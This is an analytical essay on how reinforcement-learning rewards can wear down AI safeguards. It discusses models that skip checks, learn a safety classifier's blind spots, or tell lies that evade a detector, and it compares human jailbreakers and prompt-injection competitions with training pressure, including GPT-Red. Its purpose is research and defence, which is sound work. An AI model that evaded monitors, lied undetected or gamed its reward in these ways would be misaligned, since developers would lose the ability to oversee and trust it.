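Suppose an agent spends x minutes on the work and y minutes checking it, with ten minutes in total. The developer values the result at √x + √y but rewards only x. If the agent starts with two minutes of work and eight of checking, the value is 4.24. As training shifts time towards the work, the value rises to 4.47 at an even split, then falls to 3.16 when the agent no longer checks anything. The reward rises throughout, from 2 to 10, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady progress.

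Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in an example about recommending content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two of these the reward included.

In their model, the loss can also grow without limit. This requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In the agent example, the loss is limited because the time spent checking can't fall below zero minutes.

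#### A safeguard that costs nothing

Now suppose a separate program does the checking while the agent works. The limits become x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 10, with no shared total. The reward is still highest when x is 10, and any y from 0 to 10 gives the same reward. Cutting back on checks frees no time for work, so the proof fails at its second step. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the checks to decline, though they could for other reasons, such as spillover in the agent's weights.

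A reward can oppose a safeguard that isn't in its formula. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks when it runs its checks and 70% when it skips them to save time. If the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, skipping the checks earns 0.1 more on average, so the reward opposes them. With β at 0.05, an agent that skipped its checks 10% of the time before training would skip them about 45% of the time at the optimum.

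Refusing to discuss poisons doesn't interfere with learning mathematics, but a safeguard that operates during a task is more likely to interfere with that task. An agent that waits for a person to approve an action loses time, and a model that considers whether a request is harmful uses some of the reasoning it is allowed. Developers often want shorter responses too, and if they reward brevity, a model that skips such reasoning gains reward even when its answer is no better.

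The theorem describes the end point of optimization. Early stopping or a KL penalty would leave some of the checking in place, but the reward would still push toward less checking.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to keep the omitted attributes fixed while the agent improves the others. In the example, holding checking at five minutes would leave five for work, which gives the highest value. But the developer has to know which attributes to protect, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the list is long and partly unknown. The other is to revise the reward regularly so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. They prove that this works if the agent doesn't waste resources or change things too much between revisions.

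Adding the missing attribute to the reward may not be enough. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), the philosopher Neth objected that the original model covered only rewards that leave out an attribute. The paper studies rewards that include every attribute but weight them differently than the designer does. Suppose the agent has ten minutes and earns 1 for each minute of work and 0.5 for each minute of checking. It still earns the most by working for all ten minutes, just as it would if checking earned nothing. If each minute of checking earned more than 1, the agent would check for all ten minutes and do no work.

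Cross and colleagues prove that harmful weightings of this kind exist whenever at least one efficient outcome is bad. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. They stress that the proof doesn't show how likely such weightings are. A developer who chose the weights carefully, or made each extra minute of checking worth less than the one before, could avoid the problem in this example.

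#### Telling spillover from competition

The two mechanisms need different repairs. If spillover has damaged a safeguard, training on a few safety examples may restore it with little loss in task performance. If the safeguard competes with the task, restoring it lowers the reward, and further training on the same reward will weaken it again.

A developer can therefore restore the safeguard, see whether the task score drops, and then continue the original training for a while. Guo and colleagues did the first part. After they repaired their Llama models' refusals, scores on general tests mostly stayed within about two points, although one fell by 10.6. This suggests that the models could have kept their other abilities without losing their refusals. But those tests didn't measure the skill the fine-tuning taught, so they can't completely rule out competition between that skill and the refusals.

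## What happens when passing the safeguard is itself rewarded?

When a task competes with a safeguard, a developer can also reward responses that pass the safeguard. Developers usually run each response through a safety classifier, a model trained to label responses as safe or harmful, and reward the "safe" label. Some instead use a reward model trained on safety judgements, or a general language model as a judge. Refusals normally pass the classifier and harmful answers normally fail, so the developer expects this reward to support the safeguard.

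The reward depends on the classifier's label, so a harmful answer that the classifier misses earns as much as a refusal, and more if another part of the reward favours answering. The label can also be correct even when the model's reasoning is wrong. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that make the correct safety decision about an image but support it with invented details.

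### Three possible outcomes

Suppose the reference model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, gives harmful answers that the classifier detects 9% of the time, and gives harmful answers that it misses 1% of the time. With β at 0.2, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of an outcome by exp(5), or about 148, for each extra point of reward. At the optimum, the shares are:

| What earns 1 point | Refusals | Detected harm | Undetected harm | Responses that pass |
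|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 91% |
| Passing the classifier | 98.8% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Complying | 5.7% | 84.9% | 9.4% | 15.1% |
| Each of the two | 36.4% | 3.6% | 60.0% | 96.4% |

If the reward depends only on passing the safeguard, refusals and undetected harmful answers earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 90 to 1. Training shifts probability from detected harmful answers to both, which makes undetected ones slightly more common. Their share of all harmful answers rises from 10% to 94%, but only because the detected ones have nearly vanished.

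If the model earns one point for passing the classifier and another for complying, an undetected answer earns 2 points and a refusal earns 1. Undetected harm then reaches 60%. A developer who watched only the classifier would see the pass rate improve from 91% to 96% while harmful answers rose from 10% to 64%. Without the classifier, harm would have been higher (94%), but most of it would have been detectable. The reward for complying therefore drives the search for blind spots, and the classifier's errors determine which ones the model finds.

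A harsher penalty for detected answers hardly helps. If they earn 0 instead of 1, undetected harm reaches 62%. Penalties worked better in the earlier example of agents and monitors because every circumvention there was equally likely to be detected. Here the classifier always misses the same answers, and training can favour those. If the model couldn't distinguish the harmful answers the classifier misses from those it catches, harmful answers would earn 1.1 on average, and undetected harm would rise only to about 1.5%.

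The reassuring result for the classifier alone also depends on the starting model. Suppose 5% of a model's responses are refusals, 90% are harmful answers the classifier detects, and 5% are harmful answers it misses. After training on the classifier alone, 47% of the model's responses are undetected harmful answers. The reward still doesn't favour these answers over refusals, but the model rarely refused at the start, so it had no common, honest way to pass.

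### Safety classifiers in training runs

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran a close real-world counterpart, training a Llama and a Qwen chat model with GRPO. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm assigned by Jev, a commercial classifier. On the remaining 60% of prompts, the reward discouraged refusals. They measured undetected harm by counting responses that Jev confidently passed but another classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled unsafe.

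These responses usually became a larger share of the remaining harm, but their number fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. This is lower than the 1.1% in the example, perhaps because the probability can still be slightly higher for a refusal than for a missed answer. If the refusal scores 0.99 and the missed answer 0.95, training favours the refusal.

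Rounding Jev's verdict to 0 or 1 removes that difference. When Lee and colleagues did this, undetected harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs. Nothing rewarded the model for complying with harmful prompts, but the reward against refusing other prompts may also have made it refuse harmful ones less often. Little would have counteracted this effect, because in 92% of the groups of responses to a harmful prompt, every response got the same rounded score, so the group provided no training signal. This explanation fits the finding that the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where harmless and harmful requests can be hard to tell apart, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it.

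A standard safety test would have missed the problem, because the Llama model's compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% with the rounded reward.

They also added a reward for helpfulness, only on harmless prompts. Llama's compliance on HarmBench ended at 1.7% and 3.3% in two runs, compared with 4.0% and 15.3% without that reward. One of the two Qwen runs got worse. Even so, a helpfulness reward evidently doesn't have to drive a model into the classifier's blind spots if the developer doesn't give it on harmful requests.

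#### When undetected lies earn more

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, deliberately rewarded lies that evaded a lie detector. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. They used these values to label pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained a Llama model with GRPO. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained model lied in most of its responses, and nearly all the lies got past the detector used in training. When the detector caught more than 90%, the model stayed mostly honest.

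The three-outcome example wouldn't predict this honesty, since an undetected lie always earned a point more than the truth. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model failed to recognise the few undetected lies. A reward model that couldn't tell detected lies from undetected ones would favour the truth once the detector caught about a third of all lies. The actual threshold was much higher, so the reward model had probably learned part of the difference. More accurate reward models generally led to more lying. The honest results therefore depended partly on the reward model being inaccurate, which may not be the case for a developer with better models.

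DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of responses and doesn't try out new ones, held the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. Penalising a model's visible reasoning carries a similar risk because it can hide misbehaviour without removing it.

### Over-optimization of reward models

The general problem is older than these experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy is trained to raise an imperfect score. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against them. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

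Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The curves that fitted the true score were

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a describes the initial gain and b how quickly over-optimization eats into it. Best-of-n means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose its curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000.

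For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at a distance of d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the peak is at 2.7, and the whole gain is gone by 7.4. Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a hardly changed. Reducing b to 0.4 moves the peak to 4.5 and raises the peak score by about a third. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

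More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that

gain in true score ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true scores, K the KL divergence, M the number of human comparisons and p the fraction of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the limit on true gain stops rising, though the proxy score may not. With p at 1, increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the logarithm from 9.9 to 19.1. Ten thousand times as much data therefore supports only about twice the divergence. Their experiments fitted the predicted shape well, but they selected or reweighted responses and didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning.

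These curves show average quality, so a developer can't use them to estimate the risk of a rare dangerous answer. The average may still be rising while such answers become more common.

### Noise, extrapolation and adversarial selection

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

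Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is true quality plus an unrelated error, the highest-scoring responses tend to have errors that raise their scores. For example, if quality and error are normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point above average in quality. True quality still rises with the score, so Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise can't explain the declines in quality they saw. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough, a higher score can mean lower quality among the top responses.

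Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces responses unlike those on which the measure worked, and the measure no longer tracks the true goal. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true scores mainly to this effect. A safety classifier trained on ordinary harmful answers could fail in the same way if optimization leads the policy to a style absent from the classifier's training data.

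In causal Goodhart, the optimizer changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. If the safe answers in a classifier's training data were mostly polite, a policy might learn to give harmful answers politely.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goal. In the version Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, someone rewards the agent for a measure, and the agent then pursues its old goal plus the measure. The three-outcome example has this form when complying earns a point. Compliance plays the role of the old goal, though the calculation doesn't require the model to intend anything. When the reward comes only from the classifier, there is no old goal, and undetected harm barely grows.

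Averaging several classifiers reduces noise, and fresh labels reduce extrapolation errors, but neither removes the incentive to find the remaining errors. Even rare errors therefore matter in the adversarial case.

### Larger and retrained classifiers

In the example where passing and complying both earn a point, suppose a better classifier cuts the initial share of undetected harmful answers from 1% to 0.1%. Their share after training then falls from 60% to 13%, and another tenfold improvement lowers it to 1.5%. But halving β from 0.2 to 0.1, which strengthens optimization, raises the share to 69% even with the best of these classifiers, more than offsetting the hundredfold improvement.

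Experiments with language-model judges show real but incomplete gains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

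Even the strong judge couldn't make up for gaps in the criteria. Judges given no criteria preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's, which had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A list of safety criteria could fail in the same way if it left out a kind of harm.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, rewarded small models for convincing a judge that their answers to school mathematics problems were correct. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smallest model's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Better judges were generally harder to fool, but size was a poor predictor of this across model families. Late in training, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the wrong answers from the same small model. That model could solve only a third of the problems, so it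 often had no honest way to pass, much like the model that rarely refused.

Combining classifiers helps less if they make the same mistakes. In one test, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, and another classifier, Llama-Guard-3, confidently passed 15 of those 30. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 3. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists other defences, such as leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step or repairing the criteria before training starts.

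Retraining on the policy's new responses is more promising against extrapolation. Gao and colleagues calculate that using k reward models in turn, each trained afresh, adds b × d × log k to the true score. In the example where the gain had vanished at a distance of 7.4, four reward models would restore a gain of 5.1. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, so whoever supplies the labels has to recognise the harm that the old one missed, which is difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the 10 harmful responses that people found among those Jev had confidently passed.

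Updating the model doesn't necessarily fix the problem, either. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test with a newer version of Jev, it made 29 confident misses instead of 30.

### Stronger KL penalties

Raising β from 0.2 to 1 limits undetected harm in the example to 2.7% when complying earns a point. But the stronger penalty also slows useful changes. When only passing the safeguard is rewarded, 3.5% of responses are still detected harm, compared with less than 0.1% when β is 0.2.

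A KL penalty makes most sense as a defense against extrapolation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that typical outputs avoid this problem, while heavy optimization moves outside the typical range. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, as in the earlier two-outcome example, the penalty worked much like stopping early. It didn't improve the true score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

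Using a detector that caught about 70% of lies, Cundy and Gleave found that lying fell towards zero as they raised β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. The penalty kept the model close to a reference model that was already fairly honest, so it wouldn't help a developer whose reference model wasn't. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that such strong penalties are practical at the largest scale, where developers have been lowering β.

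### A check kept out of training

A developer can also use a separate classifier or a team of human reviewers only to measure the result, keeping their judgments out of the reward. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for exploiting this separate check's errors, although the model can still learn to exploit them if the reward classifier makes the same errors.

Even a poor check can reveal a large change. Suppose it catches only one in ten of the harmful answers that the reward classifier misses. If those missed answers rise from 1% to 60% of all responses, the portion it catches rises from 0.1% to 6%. It may miss a smaller change. Lee and colleagues also trained Llama with an open classifier, WildGuard, as the reward. They measured no increase in undetected harm with one outside check, but a rise from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run with another. They therefore recommend using at least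 two outside checks.

A check can also flag harmless responses. Two people reviewed responses from two Llama runs that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, and judged only 13.3% of them harmful. The reviewers often disagreed, so some of these responses may be borderline. Human review is therefore useful for estimating the amount of undetected harm, while an automatic check can track changes throughout the run at much lower cost.

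Even if the check is kept out of the reward formula, a developer can still optimize against it by hand. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck. A developer who trains 20 bad models and releases one if any pass has a 64% chance of releasing a bad model. Choosing the best-looking checkpoint from a single run has the same effect, but more weakly. A developer who uses the check to choose between models needs a second, previously unused check to decide whether to release the chosen one.

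## How well do human attackers stand in for each kind of pressure?

People have attacked language models millions of times, and much of the record is public. There is far less evidence about training runs that wore down a safeguard. How well the record of human attacks can substitute for evidence from training depends on how closely a jailbreaker's search resembles the search that training performs.

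| | Jailbreaker | Reinforcement learning | Likely error in a forecast based on jailbreakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A harmful response | A higher reward | Too high, unless circumvention raises the reward |
| What changes | The input | The weights | Too low for learned safeguards |
| Next attempt | Chosen after studying the last failure | Sampled from the current policy | Too high |
| Feedback | The response, sometimes a verdict | A number for each response | Either way |
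| Number of attempts | Tens of thousands per model in big competitions | Possibly millions | Too low |
| Gains | Pass between people until the developer fixes the weakness | Stay in the weights | Too low |

A jailbreaker always wants the safeguard to fail, while training moves towards failure only if failure raises the reward. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions and hide this from the user. The participants used indirect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They competed for $40,000 in prizes, which they could win only by attacking the agents.

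A jailbreaker also leaves the model unchanged, so it refuses the next person's plain request as reliably as before. Training changes the model's tendency to refuse, and this seems to be the more powerful method. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared attacks that fine-tune a model with attacks that only change its input. In eight of nine models, fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests by more than the best of five input attacks did. The exception was an "uncensored" model not designed to resist jailbreaks. These were deliberate attacks, so they indicate how much changing the weights can weaken refusals, not how much ordinary training will. There was also no clear correlation between the success of the two kinds of attack, so a developer can't assume that a model that resists jailbreaks will keep its refusals during training.

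### Choosing attempts and learning from them

People have an advantage in choosing what to try next. In the earlier example of a three-step circumvention, an agent with a 1% chance at each step completed all three in one attempt in a million. A person who can see which steps worked and keep them needs about 300 attempts on average.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder version of this advantage at OpenAI. One model attacked another, either in independent attempts or in a series where it saw the result of each attempt before making the next. For the same number of queries, the series succeeded more often, most clearly when the number was large. Human attackers work in series, while training samples a batch of independent attempts, so on this point the human record overstates what training would find. The difference is smaller for agents, which can try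 something else after a failure within a single attempt.

Human attackers and training get different feedback, so results from human attackers can overstate or understate the threat from training. If every attempt in a batch fails, a person may still learn a good deal, for example from a refusal that explains what the model objected to. Training gets nothing from that batch, because a reward of 0 doesn't indicate what would have scored 1. Once a few attempts succeed, training has the advantage, because it can use each score to slightly adjust billions of weights.

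Automatic judges can be wrong about whether a jailbreak succeeded. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a blind human audit of 500 responses in a study of repeated jailbreak attempts. A judge called Granite had counted some responses from one small Qwen model as successful jailbreaks, but the auditors found only 14% of those responses harmful. For a second judge, the figure was 79%. A published success rate may therefore be several times too high, and the error will carry over into any forecast based on it.

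### Counting attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest human record in these sources, about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models, or roughly 82,000 attempts per model. A training run with five million attempts, as in the earlier example of rare successes, would make about sixty times as many against a single model. More attempts find more weaknesses, so this difference in volume leads the human record to underestimate how many weaknesses training would find.

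It's hard to say by how much. Earlier researchers fitted a power law to the success of repeated jailbreak attempts, which could be used to predict the effect of each tenfold increase in attempts. *Escaping Alignment* found that success doesn't follow a fixed power law, and that the shape of the curve after many attempts may depend on the hardest prompts in the test set.

A hypothetical set of 100 harmful prompts illustrates the difficulty. Ninety of them each have a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard per attempt, and the other 10 each have a chance of one in 100,000. About 9 prompts have succeeded after 10 attempts on each, and about 57 after 100 attempts. The total then slows to about 90 after 1,000 attempts, 91 after 10,000 and 96 after 100,000, although extending the early trend would have predicted all 100 well before 1,000. The early attempts give almost no information about the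 10 hardest prompts, which may be the ones a developer cares about most.

### Keeping what works

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 8,648 of participants' 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants as a group hardly improved over the competition. Successes against some models did come faster at times, possibly after someone found an approach that worked widely.

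At a constant success rate of 3.2%, every thousand attempts produce about 32 successes. If training instead doubles the odds of success every ten updates, a policy that starts at 3.2% reaches 51% after 50 updates.

Developers also undo the gains that human attackers make. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three recent models with automated attacks. Fixed templates, which don't adapt to the model's responses, worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model, but the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on between 5.0% and 8.8% of the harmful aims, depending on the model. A jailbreaker who relies on last year's discoveries has to start again with each release. During a training run, nobody removes the optimizer's gains unless the developer notices them, so they can build up further than the record of human attacks suggests.

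### How the human record has aged

In 2024, people were clearly better attackers than automated methods. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defended models through a chat window, with at most 30 minutes per attempt. On the three models that allowed a direct comparison, the testers' success rate on harmful requests was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the model.

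The comparison favoured the human testers in one respect. They could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes on the main test needed more than one turn, while researchers had built the automated attacks for a single turn. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two, but their results do show that a defence's robustness to automated attacks was a poor guide to its robustness to human ones. The testers had more success against the defence CYGNET than against another, RR, although CYGNET was more robust against automated attacks.

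Human attackers were still effective in late 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared a human competition with an automated search on 29 shared scenarios, and at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario.

By July 2026, an automated attacker had overtaken people on at least one test. OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for making other models fail. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker succeeded on 84% of scenarios in a replica of the prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for people.

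The 13% may be an average over individual human attacks. It can hardly be the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded, because participants in the original competition together broke even the most robust model in 35% of the scenarios. If it is an average, the comparison is between a typical human attack and one that GPT-Red could test and revise before submitting. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

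Even with those reservations, GPT-Red is useful evidence about opposing rewards. It started from GPT-5.5, which did about as well as people when it had only one try and couldn't test its attack first. On ten tasks that required stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but fell behind on the harder ones, although both used the same tools. So a reward for circumvention made an already competent attacker much better. Results from human attackers would have understated this change, at least for a run on that scale.

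#### The gap in capability

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, offer a reason to expect human attackers to fall further behind. They set language models to attack one another in more than 600 pairings, using methods that imitate human jailbreakers, and compared success with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Their fitted curve has the form

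log-odds of success = k × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score) + b

with median values of 1.73 for k and −0.79 for b. They assume that a human attacker would score 89.8%. Against a target that scores 80%, the formula then gives the human a success rate of about 64%. Against an equal, it gives 31%. The rate drops to 11% for a target at 95% and to 2% for one at 98%.

These forecasts rest on an assumed human score, and nobody measured them on people. Dziemian and colleagues did test human attackers, and found only a weak link between a model's capability and how often people broke it (a correlation of −0.31 across 13 models, which could easily be chance). The results may still be compatible, because the large differences in developers' safety training could hide an effect of capability. Panfilov and colleagues found the same kind of exception in four early Llama models,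 which were much more robust than their scores predicted. They also warn that their method may miss people's ability to carry a discovery from one harmful request to the next, and the possibility that a developer trains a weak model into a specialised attacker. GPT-Red is a later example of how much specialised training can add to a strong model.

When training works against a learned safeguard, the same model both looks for ways around the safeguard and does the refusing. A more capable model is therefore better at both, while human attackers are no more capable than before. If the curve is roughly right, a future model could resist nearly all human jailbreakers and still be as exposed as ever to a reward that opposes the safeguard. Results from human attacks would then look more reassuring each year even though the danger from training has not shrunk.

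### Helpfulness rewards

When a helpfulness score rates answers to dangerous requests above refusals, jailbreakers and training both push the model to comply. But training changes the model itself, so it can also affect people who make plain requests. Suppose a model refuses a plain request for a poison 95% of the time, and a jailbreaker finds a wording that it refuses only 10% of the time. If 10,000 other people make the plain request, they still get about 500 answers. If training instead lowers the refusal rate for the plain request to 55%, they get about 4,500 answers without needing any skill.

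A count of known jailbreaks understates how much a helpfulness reward that opposes the safeguard can weaken refusals of harmful requests made without a jailbreak. It also misses narrower damage, where the model still refuses requests for insults but no longer refuses questions about poisons, because a jailbreaker who gets an answer has no reason to check which plain requests the model still refuses.

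For strange inputs, human attackers instead overstate the pressure, because such inputs don't come up in training on a helpfulness score. If a model answers a harmful request only when it is worded in a way that took a jailbreaker an afternoon to find, the reward has no such answers to reinforce. A successful jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that training will begin to erode the model's refusals. It is better evidence if the model occasionally answers plainly worded harmful requests and the score ranks those answers above refusals.

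### Misaligned or deceived?

Some writers use jailbreaks as evidence about what safety training taught the model. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a LessWrong post, treats them as cases of inner misalignment, in which a model behaves as intended during training but has learned a rule other than the intended one.

The post considers only plainly harmful requests. It argues that the training signal for these was correct, since no annotator would have approved a recipe for a nerve agent. The model's training data also contains enough information for it to learn that helping is wrong, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem. Yet simple tricks continue to work, and new ones appear after each repair. The post concludes that the model has learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people cause serious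 harm, which give the right answer only on inputs like those in training. It takes this as evidence against the view that alignment will be easy because human values are common in the training data. If that view were right, this rule should have been one of the easiest to learn.

One commenter objects that a model's values aren't bad just because someone fooled it into doing harm. Another adds that many jailbreaks tell the model a false story that, if true, would make answering the right thing to do. The model can't check the story, believes it too readily, and then makes a reasonable moral decision. On this view, the model has "just been conned", and the story's success suggests that moral reasons influence what the model does.

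The response to this is that most jailbreaks don't work by making the model believe something false. The post similarly claims that models apparently know a request is harmful even while they comply. Nobody in the exchange has figures on how common each kind of jailbreak is, though one commenter points out that collections of real jailbreaks could settle the question.

Both readings probably fit some cases. The commenter who defends the deception account also says that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak tends to make it much less effective. A false story should still deceive the model when paraphrased, so the exact wording must also matter. One could test whether the story matters by changing just enough of a successful jailbreak's wording that the story no longer justifies an answer. If the model went back to refusing, the story's moral content had mattered.

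Another reply denies that a language model has a single set of values. The model can produce many characters, and some jailbreaks bring out one other than the assistant the developer trained. The post's author answers that users need the model to be safe whichever character responds. Likewise, a training update that makes a harmful character more likely is as damaging as one that corrupts the assistant.

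Deception has no direct counterpart in a weight update, because an update contains no claims, true or false. If a model gives dangerous information only to people who seem to have a good reason, it doesn't give it in response to plain requests, so training has no such answers to reinforce. Jailbreaks that rely on deception therefore overstate what training would do to refusals of plain requests. If a jailbreak gets the model to comply while it still treats the request as harmful, the tendency to comply is already present in some form, and a reward could strengthen it. Jailbreaks of this kind are a better guide to the effects of training.

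Training can still involve deception indirectly. Real users send prompts with false stories, and some of these may end up in a training set. If the helpfulness score favours answering them, the model would learn to be more credulous, and this habit could spread to prompts with weaker stories or none. The deception in this case comes from the prompt, and the training update only reinforces the model's response to it.

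### Restrictions outside the model

Human attackers are a closer match for agents rewarded for completing tasks within external restrictions. Training doesn't change these restrictions, so the attacker and the agent both have to find a way past them.

Human attackers in a competition can score only by defeating the safeguard, much like an agent whose task is impossible within the rules. Their results therefore best approximate the pressure that such tasks put on a safeguard and overstate the pressure from tasks that an agent can solve by permitted means.

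Human attackers and agents in training also face different targets. Most jailbreakers try to persuade a model, while an agent in a sealed environment faces ordinary software, which can't be persuaded. People who test computer systems for weaknesses are a better comparison for that agent, and some events combine the two skills. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses one such event, a ten-day contest with 217 active participants and 11 challenges. About 98% of participants solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had multi-step defences.

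A safeguard that takes several steps to defeat should slow training even more than it slows people, at least early in the run, because an agent that gets past two of three layers usually earns no more reward than one that gets past none. A developer who reasoned from the contest would therefore expect training to find a complete route sooner than it does. Later in the run, the developer can make the opposite error. The contestants had only ten days, whereas the agent can practise on millions of legitimate programming tasks and get better at each step. Its first complete success can also change its behaviour on every later attempt.

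A few inventive attackers can account for much of what a crowd achieves, whether the crowd consists of people or of agents that pass notes to one another, as those in the July 2026 incident did. In the prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. Four people supplied all the attacks in four of those groups. For both people and agents, average success per attempt understates what one good discovery can do once others start to use it.

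### Attackers who see the verdicts

Human attackers match training pressure most closely when training rewards a response both for passing a safety classifier and for complying with the request. It then rewards what a jailbreaker wants, a harmful answer that gets past the classifier. The nearest human equivalent is a persistent attacker who has unlimited attempts and sees the classifier's verdict on each.

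Training gets a verdict on every response it scores, but few human attackers have such good access. The testers Li and colleagues hired saw only the model's responses. Participants in the prompt-injection competition could request a verdict, but did so for only 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. An attacker who can't see verdicts, or ignores them, is a poor stand-in for training, as the failure of fixed templates against recent models shows. For this condition, results from human attackers mostly underestimate the pressure that training applies.

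GPT-Red is a better stand-in than any human attacker because it is also a policy that learned from verdicts. Its training suggests three things to expect from a policy rewarded for getting past a classifier.

Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against fixed defending models did well mainly against those models and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. In another run, an attacker trained against nine fixed models, and an attack that worked against one often failed against the rest. A policy that trains against one fixed classifier may likewise learn that classifier's blind spots. A second classifier could catch much of what the first misses, though Lee and colleagues' overlapping classifiers show that a developer can't count on this.

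GPT-Red's simple attacks appeared early in training, and the stronger, more complex kinds emerged only later. A short trial run would have shown only the simple ones. Human red-teaming before a run has the same limitation, because it ends after days or weeks, at whatever level of skill the attackers have reached by then.

Finally, the search extends to the scoring itself, and training reinforces the use of any loophole it finds there. Wallace and colleagues say that an attacking model can often "cheat" by altering parts of a test that a real attacker couldn't reach, so they used automatic checks to give such attempts a reward of 0. Human contestants also look for loopholes in the rules, but organisers can disqualify them, and most contestants have a reputation to protect.

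The record of human attacks can still overstate how vulnerable a classifier is to a policy in training. A jailbreaker controls the whole input and can make it as odd as necessary, whereas the policy has to respond to the developer's prompts, and a KL penalty may keep it close to its usual way of writing. The policy then can't trigger some of the classifier errors that a jailbreaker could.

### Rewards that ignore the safeguard

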